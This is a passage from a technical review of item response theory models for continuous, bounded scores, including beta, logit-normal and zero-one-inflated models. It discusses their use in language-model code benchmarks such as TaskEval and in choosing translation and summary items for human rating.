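*Homogeneous Case of the Continuous Response Model* (Samejima, 1973) presents an early continuous model. It starts from ordered grades, which some models of human and machine judges also use, and lets their number grow without limit. If an examiner marks an item from 0 to m, each grade has its own difficulty, and the chance of reaching at least that grade rises with ability along an S-shaped curve. Dividing the grade by m gives a score z between 0 and 1. As m increases, the possible scores get closer together, and in the limit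 every value of z has its own difficulty.

*A General Model for the Homogeneous Case of the Continuous Response* (Samejima, 1983) gives an example of a test with continuous responses. The respondent marks a line that runs from "extremely negative" through "neutral" to "extremely positive", and z is the distance of the mark from the lower end. Samejima's 1973 model covers marks anywhere except the two endpoints.

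Zopluoglu and Lockwood (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Item Response Theory Models for Mixed Discrete-Continuous Responses*, use a common version of the model, in which the logit of the score is normally distributed. In the notation used here,

log(z / (1 − z)) = a(θ − b) + e

where the noise e has the same standard deviation σ at every ability. With a = 1, b = 0 and σ = 0.5, a respondent at θ = 1 has a median score of 0.73, and about two thirds of that respondent's scores fall between 0.62 and 0.82.

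On the logit scale this is a straight line with constant noise, so an item provides the same information, a²/σ², at every ability. *Continuous Rating Scale Analytics (CoRSA)*, a 2025 paper on software for such data, points out this property. It is awkward for adaptive testing, because an algorithm that chose items by information alone would give every respondent the same items in the same order.

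*A Beta Item Response Model for Continuous Bounded Responses* (Yvonnick Noel and Bruno Dauvier, 2007) models scores with a beta distribution. This distribution covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two positive shape parameters, α and β. The density at a score x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1 − x)^(β−1), and the mean is α/(α + β). Scores cluster around the mean when α and β are both large, are all equally likely when both equal 1, and concentrate near 0 and 1 when both are below 1.

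In its simplest form, the Noel–Dauvier model sets

α = exp((θ − b)/2) and β = exp(−(θ − b)/2)

The model was also meant for ratings marked on a bounded line, where α pulls the mark toward the top and β pulls it toward the bottom. The mean is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))), which is the Rasch curve. When θ is one unit above b, α is 1.65, β is 0.61 and the mean is 0.73. The standard deviation is 0.25, which is wide for a score between 0 and 1. The full model therefore has a dispersion parameter that multiplies α and β by the same factor. For example, multiplying both by 7.4 keeps the mean at 0.73 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.11. The model has no discrimination parameter, so every item's curve is equally steep.

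### Ability and difficulty between 0 and 1

Chen, Silva Filho and colleagues (2019), in *β³-IRT*, wanted a model for two other kinds of score: the share of a student's attempts at a question that were correct, and the probability that a machine-learning classifier gave to the right answer. They put ability θ and difficulty δ on the same scale as the score, from 0 to 1. A score then follows a beta distribution with

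α = (θ/δ)^a and β = ((1 − θ)/(1 − δ))^a

The model's priors for ability and difficulty are uniform between 0 and 1, and its prior for discrimination is centered around 1.

The mean is α/(α + β), or 1/(1 + β/α). Dividing β by α gives

β/α = [(δ/(1 − δ)) / (θ/(1 − θ))]^a

This is a ratio of odds raised to the power a. Since the logit is the logarithm of the odds, β/α equals exp(−a(logit θ − logit δ)), and so

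mean = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(logit θ − logit δ)))

This is the two-parameter logistic curve, with logit θ as the ability and logit δ as the difficulty b. Suppose a respondent has θ = 0.7 and an item has δ = 0.5. The odds for θ are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the odds for δ are 1. With discrimination a = 1, the mean score is 2.33/3.33, or 0.70. With a = 2, the odds are squared to 5.44, and the mean is 5.44/6.44, or 0.845. The mean at a = 1 equals θ, so θ is the expected score on an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.

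*The interactive reading task*, a 2022 paper on automatically written English-test questions, objects that confining ability to the interval from 0 to 1 is inconsistent with ordinary IRT. For the mean score, this is only a difference of scale, because the logit of θ is an ordinary unbounded ability.

The same fact undercuts one of the main arguments for β³-IRT, that its curves can take several shapes. Plotted against θ, they are S-shaped when a is above 1, and steep at the ends but flat in the middle when a is between 0 and 1. On 33 online courses, β³-IRT predicted held-out answers better than a Noel–Dauvier model with an added discrimination parameter, and Chen and colleagues credited the flexible curves. But plotted against logit θ, all the curves with positive discrimination are ordinary logistic curves, and the other model can produce exactly the same predictions.

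The difference must then come from the fitting. Chen and colleagues drew the abilities and difficulties for β³-IRT from distributions based on the counts of right and wrong answers, but drew those for the rival model from a standard normal distribution. The rival model was probably badly trained, because on 26 of the 33 courses its log-loss (a penalty for wrong probabilities) on the continuous scores was above 0.693, the log-loss from predicting 0.5 for every answer.

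Chen and colleagues also tested 12 classifiers on data in which they had deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the examples. Most of the examples to which the model gave a negative discrimination, meaning that better classifiers scored lower on them, were mislabelled. Negative discrimination is therefore useful for finding faulty items, but getting the sign right is hard because an able respondent's high score fits both an easy item with positive discrimination and a hard item with negative discrimination.

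Ferreira-Junior, Silva Filho and colleagues (2023), in *β⁴-IRT*, simulated scores from 1,000 respondents on 1,000 items and found that the original model gave 109 discriminations the wrong sign. Their solution splits each discrimination into a sign and a size, and takes the starting values from the data. A respondent's ability starts at their average score, an item's difficulty starts at one minus its average score, and the sign comes from the correlation between the item's scores and the respondents' abilities. With these changes, the model got every sign right. In smaller simulations, with 20 to 100 respondents, it also estimated difficulties much better, although the original model estimated abilities slightly better.

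### Eighteen prompts for every programming task

Most code benchmarks have one prompt per task, so a task can look hard only because its prompt is unclear. In *TaskEval*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the difficulty of the task itself. They used all 164 problems in HumanEval+, each a short Python function, and 200 tasks from ClassEval, each one method of a larger class. GPT-4 wrote 18 prompts for each task, six phrasings at each of three levels of detail. The least detailed prompts described the goal, and the most detailed ones came close to pseudocode.

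Five models then wrote five programs for each prompt: CodeLlama 7B, MagiCoder 6.7B, DeepSeekCode 7B, CodeGemma 7B and GPT-3.5. That makes 90 programs per model and task, and 163,800 in total. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and a model's score on a task was the share of its programs that did:

score = correct programs / 90

A model that generated 63 correct programs scored 0.70. Tambon and colleagues fitted β³-IRT to these scores separately for each benchmark, treating the five models as respondents and the tasks as items.

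Two tasks show how much the prompt matters. One is to write a method that produces a database query. All five models solved it from the original prompt, but its estimated difficulty was 0.75, because the original prompt contained an example that practically gave away the query and the new prompts left it out. The other is to check that a list is sorted and that no number appears more than twice. All five models failed it with the original prompt, but its estimated difficulty was only 0.17, because clearer wording of the rule about duplicates let many programs pass. Human developers ranked the two tasks in the opposite order, rating the query task 3 and the list task 4 on a six-point scale of difficulty.

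ClassEval had more very easy and very hard tasks than HumanEval+, which had more of medium difficulty. On both benchmarks, the tasks that separated the models best tended to have difficulties between 0.2 and 0.4. In HumanEval+, tasks about number sequences and nested brackets were among the harder ones. Programs for harder tasks tended to contain more conditional statements per line, though the correlation was at best moderate.

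Some tasks had negative discriminations, so a low δ no longer meant they were easy. With a = −1 and δ = 0.2, a respondent at θ = 0.7 has an expected score of only 0.10. Tambon and colleagues inspected 12 tasks with low difficulty and negative discrimination and found faulty prompts in eight. One asked for a cosine function but didn't mention that a helper function already converted degrees to radians. The stronger models tended to convert the angle again. In other cases the stronger models' own coding habits caused the errors. On a task to keep only the integers in a list, GPT-3.5 usually chose a Python check that also accepts True and False, while CodeLlama more often chose one that doesn't.

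The examples are more convincing than the individual parameters. The fitted model explained about 93% of the variance in scores on each benchmark, but on HumanEval+ it used 333 parameters to fit 820 scores. Each discrimination is essentially the slope of a line through five points, one for each language model, and two of those models had nearly the same ability. Averaging over 90 programs makes each point more precise but does not add respondents. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that some negative discriminations might disappear if they tested more language models.

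The difficulties are also relative to models from 2024 or earlier. Much stronger models have replaced them and would probably get perfect or nearly perfect scores on many of these tasks. The lasting contribution is the design, which separates a task from the wording of its prompt.

The beta distribution may have had little effect on these results. TaskEval used the software released with β⁴-IRT, and the loss function published with that software compares each score only with the predicted mean. (The printed formula also omits the term for the failed share of a score, but the software presumably includes it, because without it the best prediction would always be 1.) If TaskEval used this loss, it in effect fitted a logistic curve to pass rates. The faults of the beta distribution would then not have affected its difficulty estimates, but the good fit would also be no evidence for that distribution.

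### Too much spread, and too little control over it

β³-IRT has no separate parameter for spread. Ability, difficulty and discrimination determine the mean, and the same three numbers then fix the standard deviation. For a respondent with θ = 0.7 and an item with δ = 0.5:

| Discrimination a | α | β | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
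| 2 | 1.96 | 0.36 | 0.845 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.84 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

An item with a gentle curve and precise scores does not fit anywhere in this table. When θ equals δ, both α and β are 1 regardless of the discrimination, so every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the standard deviation is 0.29. If 90 programs passed or failed independently with even chances, their pass rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.05. The true spread is larger because programs written from the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, but β³-IRT cannot adjust its own spread to match.

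The density also has the wrong shape. Whenever θ and δ differ, one of α and β is above 1 and the other is below 1, so the density always rises toward one end. In the second row of the table, the mean is 0.70, but the most likely scores are closest to 1. The model can't describe scores that cluster around 0.7 or 0.3, as the BLEU scores of a translation might.

A newer model corrects this by giving each item a precision parameter ν (nu). Li and Shin, in *An Extended Two-parameter Logistic Item Response Model to Handle Continuous Responses*, a 2025 paper, keep the two-parameter logistic curve for the mean μ and set

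α = νμ and β = ν(1 − μ)

The variance is then μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1), so a larger ν clusters the scores more tightly without changing the curve. With μ = 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.14 when ν = 10 and 0.05 when ν = 100.

Li and Shin applied the model to a company's programming test, in which 1,732 employees attempted up to ten of twelve items and were scored on the share of subtasks they completed. They argue that the Noel–Dauvier idea of two opposing forces suits a mark on a line better than a percentage of completed work. The parameter estimates had almost no bias in simulations with 250 respondents, but TaskEval had only five.

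Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues change the curve instead. In *A Weibull-Link Response Model for Measuring Unipolar-Skewed Constructs With Continuous Responses* (2026), they use an asymmetric curve for traits such as depression, where most people are near the bottom of the scale. This curve could suit a benchmark on which most models score close to zero, though they did not design it for that.

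Information is harder to compute for a beta distribution than for a right-or-wrong item. The squared slope of the mean divided by the variance is only a lower bound, because the shape of the distribution also changes with ability. In the Li and Shin model the exact formula is

I = [aνμ(1 − μ)]² × [ψ₁(νμ) + ψ₁(ν(1 − μ))]

where ψ₁ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Statistical software can compute it, but the results are sometimes strange. With ν = 10 the information is 2.8a² when ability equals difficulty, and it approaches a² instead of zero for respondents who are far too strong or too weak. The model treats the difference between scores of 0.999 and 0.99999 as evidence about ability, though in practice it may be rounding. When ν is below 2, an item tends to be least informative for the respondents whose ability matches its difficulty.

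The formula for β³-IRT is longer because α, β and their sum all change with ability. With δ = 0.5 and a = 1, the information about logit θ is 0.82 at θ = 0.5, 0.82 at θ = 0.7 and 0.87 at θ = 0.9. A right-or-wrong item with the same curve provides 0.25, 0.21 and 0.09. Matching difficulty to ability, the main idea of adaptive testing, would therefore help very little under β³-IRT. The value of 0.82 is also implausibly low for a score based on 90 programs, since just over three right-or-wrong answers at 0.25 each provide as much information. One recent adaptive method avoids trigamma functions by using a normal distribution whose variance depends on the expected score.

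### Perfect scores and zeros

A beta distribution also has no finite log-likelihood at exactly 0 or 1. At x = 1, the factor (1 − x)^(β−1) is infinite if β is below 1 and zero if β is above 1. But a model that solves a programming task every time scores exactly 1, and a translation can have a BLEU score of exactly 0. Samejima's 1973 model has the same problem, because the logits of 0 and 1 are infinite.

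The usual remedy is to move extreme scores slightly inward. Li and Shin divide the interval from 0 to 1 into as many equal parts as there are possible scores and replace each score with the midpoint of its part. A pass rate over 90 programs has 91 possible values, so a perfect score would become 90.5/91, or 0.9945. This choice is reasonable but somewhat arbitrary, and it affects the results. In Samejima's model, 0.9945 corresponds to 5.2 logits, but replacing 1 with 0.9999 would put the same perfect score at 9.2 logits.

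Molenaar, Cúri and Bazán (2022), in *Zero and One Inflated Item Response Theory Models for Bounded Continuous Data*, found that such adjustments can strongly distort the estimates even when only 5% of the scores lie on one of the bounds. They proposed zero-and-one inflation, which gives exact 0s and 1s probabilities of their own. (The 1983 version of Samejima's model had already allowed for this. One of its examples was a timed problem, where everyone who runs out of time gets the same score.) Each item has two thresholds, γ₀ and γ₁, with γ₀ below γ₁:

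P(score = 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(aθ − γ₀))

P(score = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aθ − γ₁)))

The remaining probability belongs to scores strictly between 0 and 1, which follow a beta distribution or another continuous model. Suppose a = 1, γ₀ = −3 and γ₁ = 1. A respondent at θ = 0 has a 5% chance of a zero, a 27% chance of a perfect score and a 68% chance of an intermediate score. At θ = 2, the chance of a perfect score rises to 73%. If the intermediate scores at θ = 0 average 0.6, the expected score there is 0.27 + 0.68 × 0.6, or 0.68. Because the expected score depends on both the chance of a perfect score and the intermediate scores, no single parameter is the item's difficulty, and finding the ability at which the expected score is one half takes a separate calculation.

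Zopluoglu and Lockwood tried the method on nearly 1.8 million answers to dictation questions in the Duolingo English Test, scored by how closely the typed sentence matched the spoken one. About 47% of the scores were exactly 1. They compared three continuous distributions for the intermediate scores, all with inflation. On held-out answers, the beta version reduced the squared error by 14.4% relative to predicting the average, Samejima's model by 11.4%, and a model based on the less common simplex distribution by 6.8%. The three models still gave nearly identical ability estimates, so the choice among them would hardly change a ranking of test-takers.

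A free R package, *BoundIRT*, is now available on CRAN and fits the beta and Samejima models with or without inflation. The number of parameters makes these models hard to fit to language-model benchmarks. An inflated model has five parameters per item, and each task in TaskEval had only five scores.

For pass rates, it is simpler to model the number of correct programs instead of the share. If each program passes independently with probability P, the chance that all 90 pass is P⁹⁰, which is 6% for P = 0.97 and 40% for P = 0.99. A perfect score therefore needs no adjustment or extra parameters. A beta distribution can still describe how P varies from prompt to prompt. BLEU, COMET and most judges' ratings are not based on such counts, so analysts of those scores still have to adjust the extreme values or model them separately.

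## Choosing which translations and summaries people should rate

Human ratings of generated text are expensive. In one translation campaign, a rater took less than 10 seconds on a three-word item and more than three minutes on a passage of several sentences, and a campaign may cover a dozen or more systems. Organizers with a limited budget usually have people rate a random part of the test set. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan looked for better ways to choose that part, including item response theory.

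The goal is to choose items on which the human ranking of the systems matches the human ranking on the full set, whereas tinyBenchmarks estimates an average. In the main version of the problem, every system has already produced its outputs and an automatic metric has scored them all, but nobody has rated any of them yet.

Each method scores every item for usefulness. If all items cost the same to rate, the organizer takes the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. This assumes that a set's usefulness is the sum of its items' scores, so the organizer can end up choosing two nearly identical sentences. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan acknowledge the problem, but the alternatives they tried did not work better.

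### A logistic curve with a ceiling

Instead of turning metric scores into passes and fails, they fit a curve to the scores themselves:

expected score = c / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is the two-parameter curve multiplied by a ceiling c, the highest expected score the item allows. For example, even the best system might have an expected score of only 0.8 on an ambiguous sentence.

With a ceiling of c, b is the ability θ at which the expected score is c/2 rather than one half. If c = 0.8 and a = 1, a system needs an ability of b + 0.51 to reach an expected score of one half. If c is below 0.5, no system can reach that score, whatever its ability.

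They fit the curve with stochastic variational inference, a fast approximation to Bayesian estimation. Abilities, difficulties and discriminations have normal priors. The algorithm represents what is known about each parameter by a simple distribution, and repeatedly adjusts the distributions' centers and spreads to increase the evidence lower bound (ELBO). This objective rewards predictions close to the observed scores and penalizes distributions far from the priors. The priors matter because a translation campaign has few respondents, typically 10 to 20 systems.

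### What the rule a × b favors

An item's usefulness is then its discrimination times its difficulty, a × b. This is meant to favor items that are both hard and good at separating systems. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan multiply the two values because they may be on different scales.

But the product has a simpler meaning. Since a(θ − b) = aθ − ab, a system with θ = 0 has an expected score of c / (1 + exp(ab)). If abilities are centered near zero, as they are under the usual prior, the rule selects the items on which an average system scores lowest relative to the ceiling. It is mostly a rule about difficulty. These four invented items, all with c = 1, show the effect:

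| Item | a | b | a × b | Expected score at θ = −1 | Expected score at θ = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| R | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| S | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Item S ranks first, although both systems fail it and it barely separates them. Item P, which separates them best, ranks third. Items Q and R separate them equally well, but Q ranks second and R last.

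An item that every system fails doesn't always rank high. The model can fit uniformly low scores with either a very high difficulty, which raises a × b, or a low ceiling, which doesn't necessarily raise it. The scores alone are hardly enough to tell these apart, so the estimates depend largely on the priors.

The normal prior on a also allows negative discriminations. An item with a = −1 and b = −4 has the same product of a and b as item S, but its curve falls as ability rises.

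Fisher information avoids some of this. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan also tried summing each item's information over the estimated abilities of all the systems. Their formula reduces to a²P(1 − P), the information for a right-or-wrong item, where P is the curve without its ceiling. For two systems at θ = −1 and θ = 1, items Q and R each provide 1.07, item P provides 0.84, and item S, which a × b ranks first, provides only 0.05.

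### Soft pairwise accuracy

To check a selection, they used campaigns in which people had already rated every item, and compared the ranking from the selected items with the ranking from the full set. They measured agreement with soft pairwise accuracy, which Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) designed to compare metrics with human raters in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*.

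Ordinary pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order, so a clear win and a near tie count equally. Soft pairwise accuracy also accounts for the confidence in each comparison.

For each pair of systems, a permutation test swaps their two scores on a random selection of items, recomputes the difference between their averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that favor the first system at least as much as the real scores do. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that the test can't tell them apart. Then

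soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of 1 − |p(full set) − p(subset)|

Suppose p is 0.01 on the full set. If p is 0.20 on the subset, the subset orders the two systems correctly and the pair contributes 0.81. If p is 0.60 on the subset, the order is wrong and the pair contributes 0.41. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would count these as 1 and 0. If the two systems are nearly tied, with p = 0.45 on the full set and 0.55 on the subset, the pair contributes 0.90, while ordinary accuracy would count it as 0.

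Soft accuracy distinguishes between metrics more finely than ordinary accuracy. On the English–German data from one campaign, Thompson and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while soft accuracy gave each a different value. When used to judge subsets of items, however, soft accuracy tends to score small subsets lower even if their ranking is perfect, because fewer ratings usually push p toward 0.5. A method can also score higher by picking items with large differences between systems.

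### How much rating the rule saves

The translation test used nine language pairs from the 2023 campaign of WMT, an annual machine translation conference that organizes human evaluations of competing systems. Each pair had 12 to 17 systems and 509 to 1,120 items. The metric was MetricX-23, a neural network trained on human ratings and one of the best available at the time. Subsets ranged from 5% to 50% of the items.

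The summarization test used SummEval, with 100 documents and 17 systems (an appendix lists 11 systems). People had rated the summaries for relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency. G-Eval, an LLM judge, provided the scores for choosing items.

The rivals to the item response rule are simple:

- **Lowest average** picks the items with the lowest metric scores.
- **Metric variance** picks those on which the systems' metric scores differ most.
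- **Metric consistency** ranks the systems on each item by metric score, and picks the items whose rankings correlate best with the ranking over the whole set.
- **Output diversity** needs no metric, and picks the items on which the systems' outputs are least alike.

The table shows how much data each method needed to match the soft pairwise accuracy of random selection. A figure of 80% means that 80 items chosen by the method did as well as 100 random ones.

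| Method | WMT 2023, human ratings | SummEval, human ratings | SummEval, G-Eval scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest average | 85.0% | 73.7% | 84.0% |
| Metric variance | 81.0% | 82.8% | 84.7% |
| Metric consistency | 71.4% | 70.6% | 87.5% |
| Output diversity | 76.8% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| a × b | 87.2% | 99.5% | 78.6% |

According to the abstract, about 70% of the data is enough. That saving of about 30% comes from metric consistency, which does not use an item response model. The abstract also lists item response theory among the methods that beat random choice, but the a × b rule saved 13% on translation, less than any competing method, and almost nothing on human ratings of summaries.

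The selection method did best on the G-Eval scores, but that saving is hard to use. The SummEval item parameters came from G-Eval scores, and anyone who has those scores for every summary already has the full G-Eval ranking. The saving would be real if the parameters came from older systems.

The differences in soft pairwise accuracy on WMT 2023 look small. Random choice averaged 91.6%, the item response rule (a × b) 92.6% and metric consistency 93.4%. Under ordinary pairwise accuracy, the item response rule's lead over random choice shrinks from 1.0 point to 0.5, so about half of the lead came from matching the confidence of the comparisons rather than their order.

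Selecting items by a single parameter did worse than random choice, with 89.0% for difficulty, 88.7% for discrimination and 84.7% for the ceiling. Fisher information reached 92.5%, practically the same as a × b. This similarity is a little surprising because the two can rank items quite differently, and it suggests that neither gives a particularly good set.

Item response theory compares better when the results are split by language pair. The a × b rule beat random choice on eight of the nine pairs from 2023, while metric consistency beat random choice on only six, though by larger margins. On ten pairs from 2024, also listed in the appendix, the average accuracies are 90.7% for random choice, 90.7% for metric consistency and 90.9% for a × b. Every method's advantage is much smaller on those pairs or has disappeared. This may be because a weaker metric was used, since MetricX-23 scores were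 probably not available for them, but people planning a new campaign clearly can't count on a 30% saving.

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan released their methods as a free Python package on PyPI, *subset2evaluate*. They recommend choosing items by metric variance or consistency when there is a reliable metric, and by output diversity when there isn't. Their recommendations don't include item response theory. In the package's summarization benchmark, which uses a different metric, items chosen by a × b produced rankings that correlated slightly less with the full ranking than those from random items (92.8% against 93.5%).

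### The selection is only as good as the metric

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan repeated the translation experiment with other metrics, 25 in all. The better a metric agreed with human ratings of individual translations, the more rating work its selections saved. BERTScore was good enough, although it was not trained on human ratings. BLEU and chrF, a similar metric that compares runs of characters, did no better than random choice and sometimes did worse.

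Both metrics penalize harmless synonyms, and a single sentence gives them little to count, so an item can appear to separate the systems by quality when they differ only in word choice. An item response model fitted to such scores would estimate how hard it is to reproduce the reference wording, which is not what people rate.

BLEU does work as a measure of how similar the systems' outputs are to each other. Used this way, it gave a soft pairwise accuracy of 92.9%, about as good as a neural measure of similarity. It needs no reference for this and only has to detect differences in wording.

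Even a good metric is an imperfect substitute for human ratings. When Zouhar, Cui and Sachan replaced MetricX-23 with the human ratings themselves, which a real organizer wouldn't have, selection by metric consistency rose from 93.4% to 96.2%. Selection by variance or by lowest average did not improve. Better metrics should therefore help metric consistency most.

A blind spot in the metric is more serious than noise. If a system makes a kind of error that the metric doesn't detect, the affected items look unremarkable, and the people who would have caught the error never see them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports such a disagreement between metrics and human raters: one system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems.

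### Why random choice is hard to beat

Random selection doesn't systematically miss any kind of item, and its errors shrink predictably as the sample grows. Suppose the difference between two systems' ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2 across items. With 100 random items, the standard error of the average difference is 0.02. If the true gap is 0.05, the better system gets the higher average rating about 99% of the time, so choosing items more carefully can add little. If the gap is 0.01, this falls to about 69%. Better selection can therefore help only with close pairs, where a metric is also least likely to match human ratings.

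In principle, it is possible to choose a better subset than a random one. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan drew 1,000 random subsets and used the human ratings to pick the best, which reached a soft pairwise accuracy of 96.1%. Picking the best of 1,000 with MetricX-23 instead gave 91.7%, the same as a single random draw. The subset that best preserves the metric's ranking is evidently not the one that best preserves the human ranking.

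Any deliberate choice of items also distorts the average scores. On WMT 2023, a system's average rating was off by 0.008 when items were chosen at random, 0.028 when they were chosen by a × b, and 0.055 when those with the lowest metric scores were chosen. Anyone who wants to report an absolute score should sample at random or correct for the selection, as tinyBenchmarks does.

Hard items also tend to take longer to rate. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan estimated rating times from the length of the source text and selected items again under a limit on total time. Favoring items that take less time to rate in an otherwise random choice raised its accuracy from 91.6% to 93.9%, more than twice the gain from a × b. Adding the a × b rule brought it to 94.7%. An organizer could get most of the benefit just by preferring shorter texts, though a test made up of short texts may miss weaknesses that appear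 only in long ones.

### Predicting usefulness from the source text

Sometimes an organizer has to choose the items before any system has translated them. Truong and colleagues predicted the difficulty of new questions from their text, and Zouhar, Cui and Sachan did something similar for translation with a family of predictors called PreCOMET. Each predictor passes the source sentence through a pretrained multilingual language model, and a small neural network turns the output into a single number.

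They trained these predictors on about 50,000 source texts from WMT campaigns before 2023. People had already rated translations of those texts, so the targets could come from human scores instead of a metric. The item response version predicts the product a × b without estimating a and b separately.

On WMT 2023, it needed 91.5% as much data as random choice, compared with 87.2% when the outputs and metric scores were available. A predictor of output diversity needed only 78.7%. The predictor of low average scores needed 106.9%, which is worse than random choice.

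The alternative is to have a few available systems translate all the texts, then compute the parameters from their outputs. With four systems, the a × b rule reached an accuracy of 91.9%, against 92.4% for the prediction from text and 91.8% for random choice. The small gain over random choice is unsurprising, since four respondents are very few for an item response model. The method could also be unfair to the four systems if they enter the competition, because the organizer would have selected texts that they translate badly.

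### Later work on difficulty and rating effort

In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (August 2025), Proietti, Perrella and colleagues compared PreCOMET with other ways to predict which texts are hard to translate. For each translation system, they correlated the predictions with human ratings of its translations, using Kendall's τ-b, and then averaged the correlations across systems. The average was 0.153 for the PreCOMET predictor of item response difficulty, 0.121 for text length alone, and 0.182 for Sentinel-src-24, which learned to predict human ratings directly from the source text.

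All three numbers are low, but the upper limit is only 0.224. That is the score of an oracle that knew the human ratings but had to give each text a single difficulty for all systems and target languages. Proietti and colleagues also compared how difficult the texts were for four translation systems, and the correlations between systems were only 0.15 to 0.22. Noisy ratings and many near-perfect translations partly explain these low values. Still, the data only weakly support the item response model's assumption that each item has one difficulty shared by all systems.

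The organizers of WMT 2025 used a newer Sentinel model to select harder source texts for three of their domains (news, speech and social media). They wanted a harder test because the best systems had scored close to 100 on most of the 2024 texts. This goal differs from ranking systems with fewer ratings. Kocmi and colleagues also had people check the selected texts for garbled passages, a sensible precaution when selecting texts with extreme predicted scores. An earlier Sentinel model predicted that "City get a nice easy draw at home" would be among the hardest English sentences to translate. The words are simple, but a translator has to know that the sentence is about football.

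Work in 2026 has focused more on choosing which systems to rate. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a rating platform that can give most of the ratings to the systems currently in the lead and some to the others. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (August 2026) tests this idea on 37 WMT campaigns with about 290,000 human evaluations. When ratings were split equally, the order of the middle and top systems stayed unstable until late in the campaign, because many of the ratings went to weak systems. Giving the leaders more ratings led to fewer mistakes in ranking the top systems.

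WMT (2026) announced that it would use dynamic sampling in its 2026 task so that people could rate all the submitted systems except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic metrics to eliminate the weaker ones first. This removes one stage at which a biased metric could decide the outcome. Dynamic sampling also needs no item parameters, only a running estimate of which systems are ahead.

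## LEGO-IRT and the logit-normal model of translation and summary scores

Zouhar, Cui and Sachan fitted a curve to metric scores to choose items for people to rate. LEGO-IRT, a framework for testing language models on less data, uses the metric scores as the measurement. *Toward a unified framework for data-efficient evaluation of large language models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits it to the BLEU scores of summaries and translations, without a threshold or human ratings. Two extensions cover several metrics or several benchmarks at once.

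### A straight line in logits

The basic version takes the logit of each score and assumes that it follows a normal distribution:

logit(Y) ~ N(aθ − b, σ²)

Y is a language model's score on an item, and σ is the item's noise, the typical distance between the logit of a score and the value on the line. Each item has its own a, b and σ, so the logit-normal model can describe an item with a gentle slope and precise scores, which β³-IRT cannot do.

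The design is the common version of Samejima's continuous model in other notation, although Liao and colleagues call it novel. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (2023) describes the same logit transformation with normal noise and three parameters per item, and credits Wang and Zeng with a 1998 method for estimating the model.

In this aθ − b notation, the curve crosses one half at θ = b/a, so b is not on the ability scale. For example, an item with a = 2 and b = 2 has a larger b than one with a = 0.5 and b = 1, but a language model needs an ability of only 1 to reach a score of one half on the first item, and an ability of 2 on the second. The parameter b instead determines the typical score of an average model. At θ = 0 the logit is −b, so the typical scores on the two items are 0.12 and 0.27.

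The estimation is Bayesian. Abilities have a standard normal prior, which sets the zero and unit of the scale. The priors are normal for b, log-normal for a and half-normal for σ, so a and σ must be positive. Keeping a positive avoids the sign errors that occurred in β³-IRT, but it also means that a negative discrimination can't flag an item on which stronger models score lower. Such an item gets an a near zero and a large σ instead, just like an item that is merely noisy.

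Liao and colleagues estimate all the parameters together by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The algorithm starts from one set of values and repeatedly proposes a change. It accepts changes that fit the scores and priors better, and sometimes ones that fit worse. Over many steps, it visits more plausible values more often. The average of the visited values of θ is the ability estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. The main alternative, expectation-maximization, is faster but gives only a single best value for each parameter.

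Scoring a new model is quick because the item parameters stay fixed. Each score gives an estimate of ability, (logit Y + b)/a, and the overall estimate is the average of these, weighted by a²/σ². Suppose a model scores 0.60 on an item with a = 1 and b = 0, and 0.27 on an item with a = 0.5 and b = 1, where both items have σ = 0.5. The separate estimates are 0.41 and 0.01, with weights 4 and 1. The combined estimate is therefore 0.33, with a standard error of 1/√5, or 0.45. Adding the standard normal prior would lower the estimate to 0.27.

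### The binary model is at the other extreme

Liao and colleagues present their model as an extension of the Rasch and two-parameter models, but it does not reduce to them as σ approaches zero, contrary to what they write. With σ = 0 and aθ − b = 1, a language model gets the same score, 0.73, every time. In the two-parameter model, it scores 1 on 73% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The expected score is the same, but the scores have no variance in the first case and the largest variance possible for that average in the second.

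Right-or-wrong answers correspond to very large noise. If aθ − b is 30 and σ is 50, about 69% of the scores are above 0.99 and 24% are below 0.01. As aθ − b and σ grow in proportion, every score approaches 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 approaches Φ((aθ − b)/σ). Test theorists used this normal curve before Birnbaum's logistic one.

A method that does include the binary model appeared a year later. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, keep the logistic curve P for the expected score and choose the parameters that minimize the sum of

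−[Y log P + (1 − Y) log(1 − P)]

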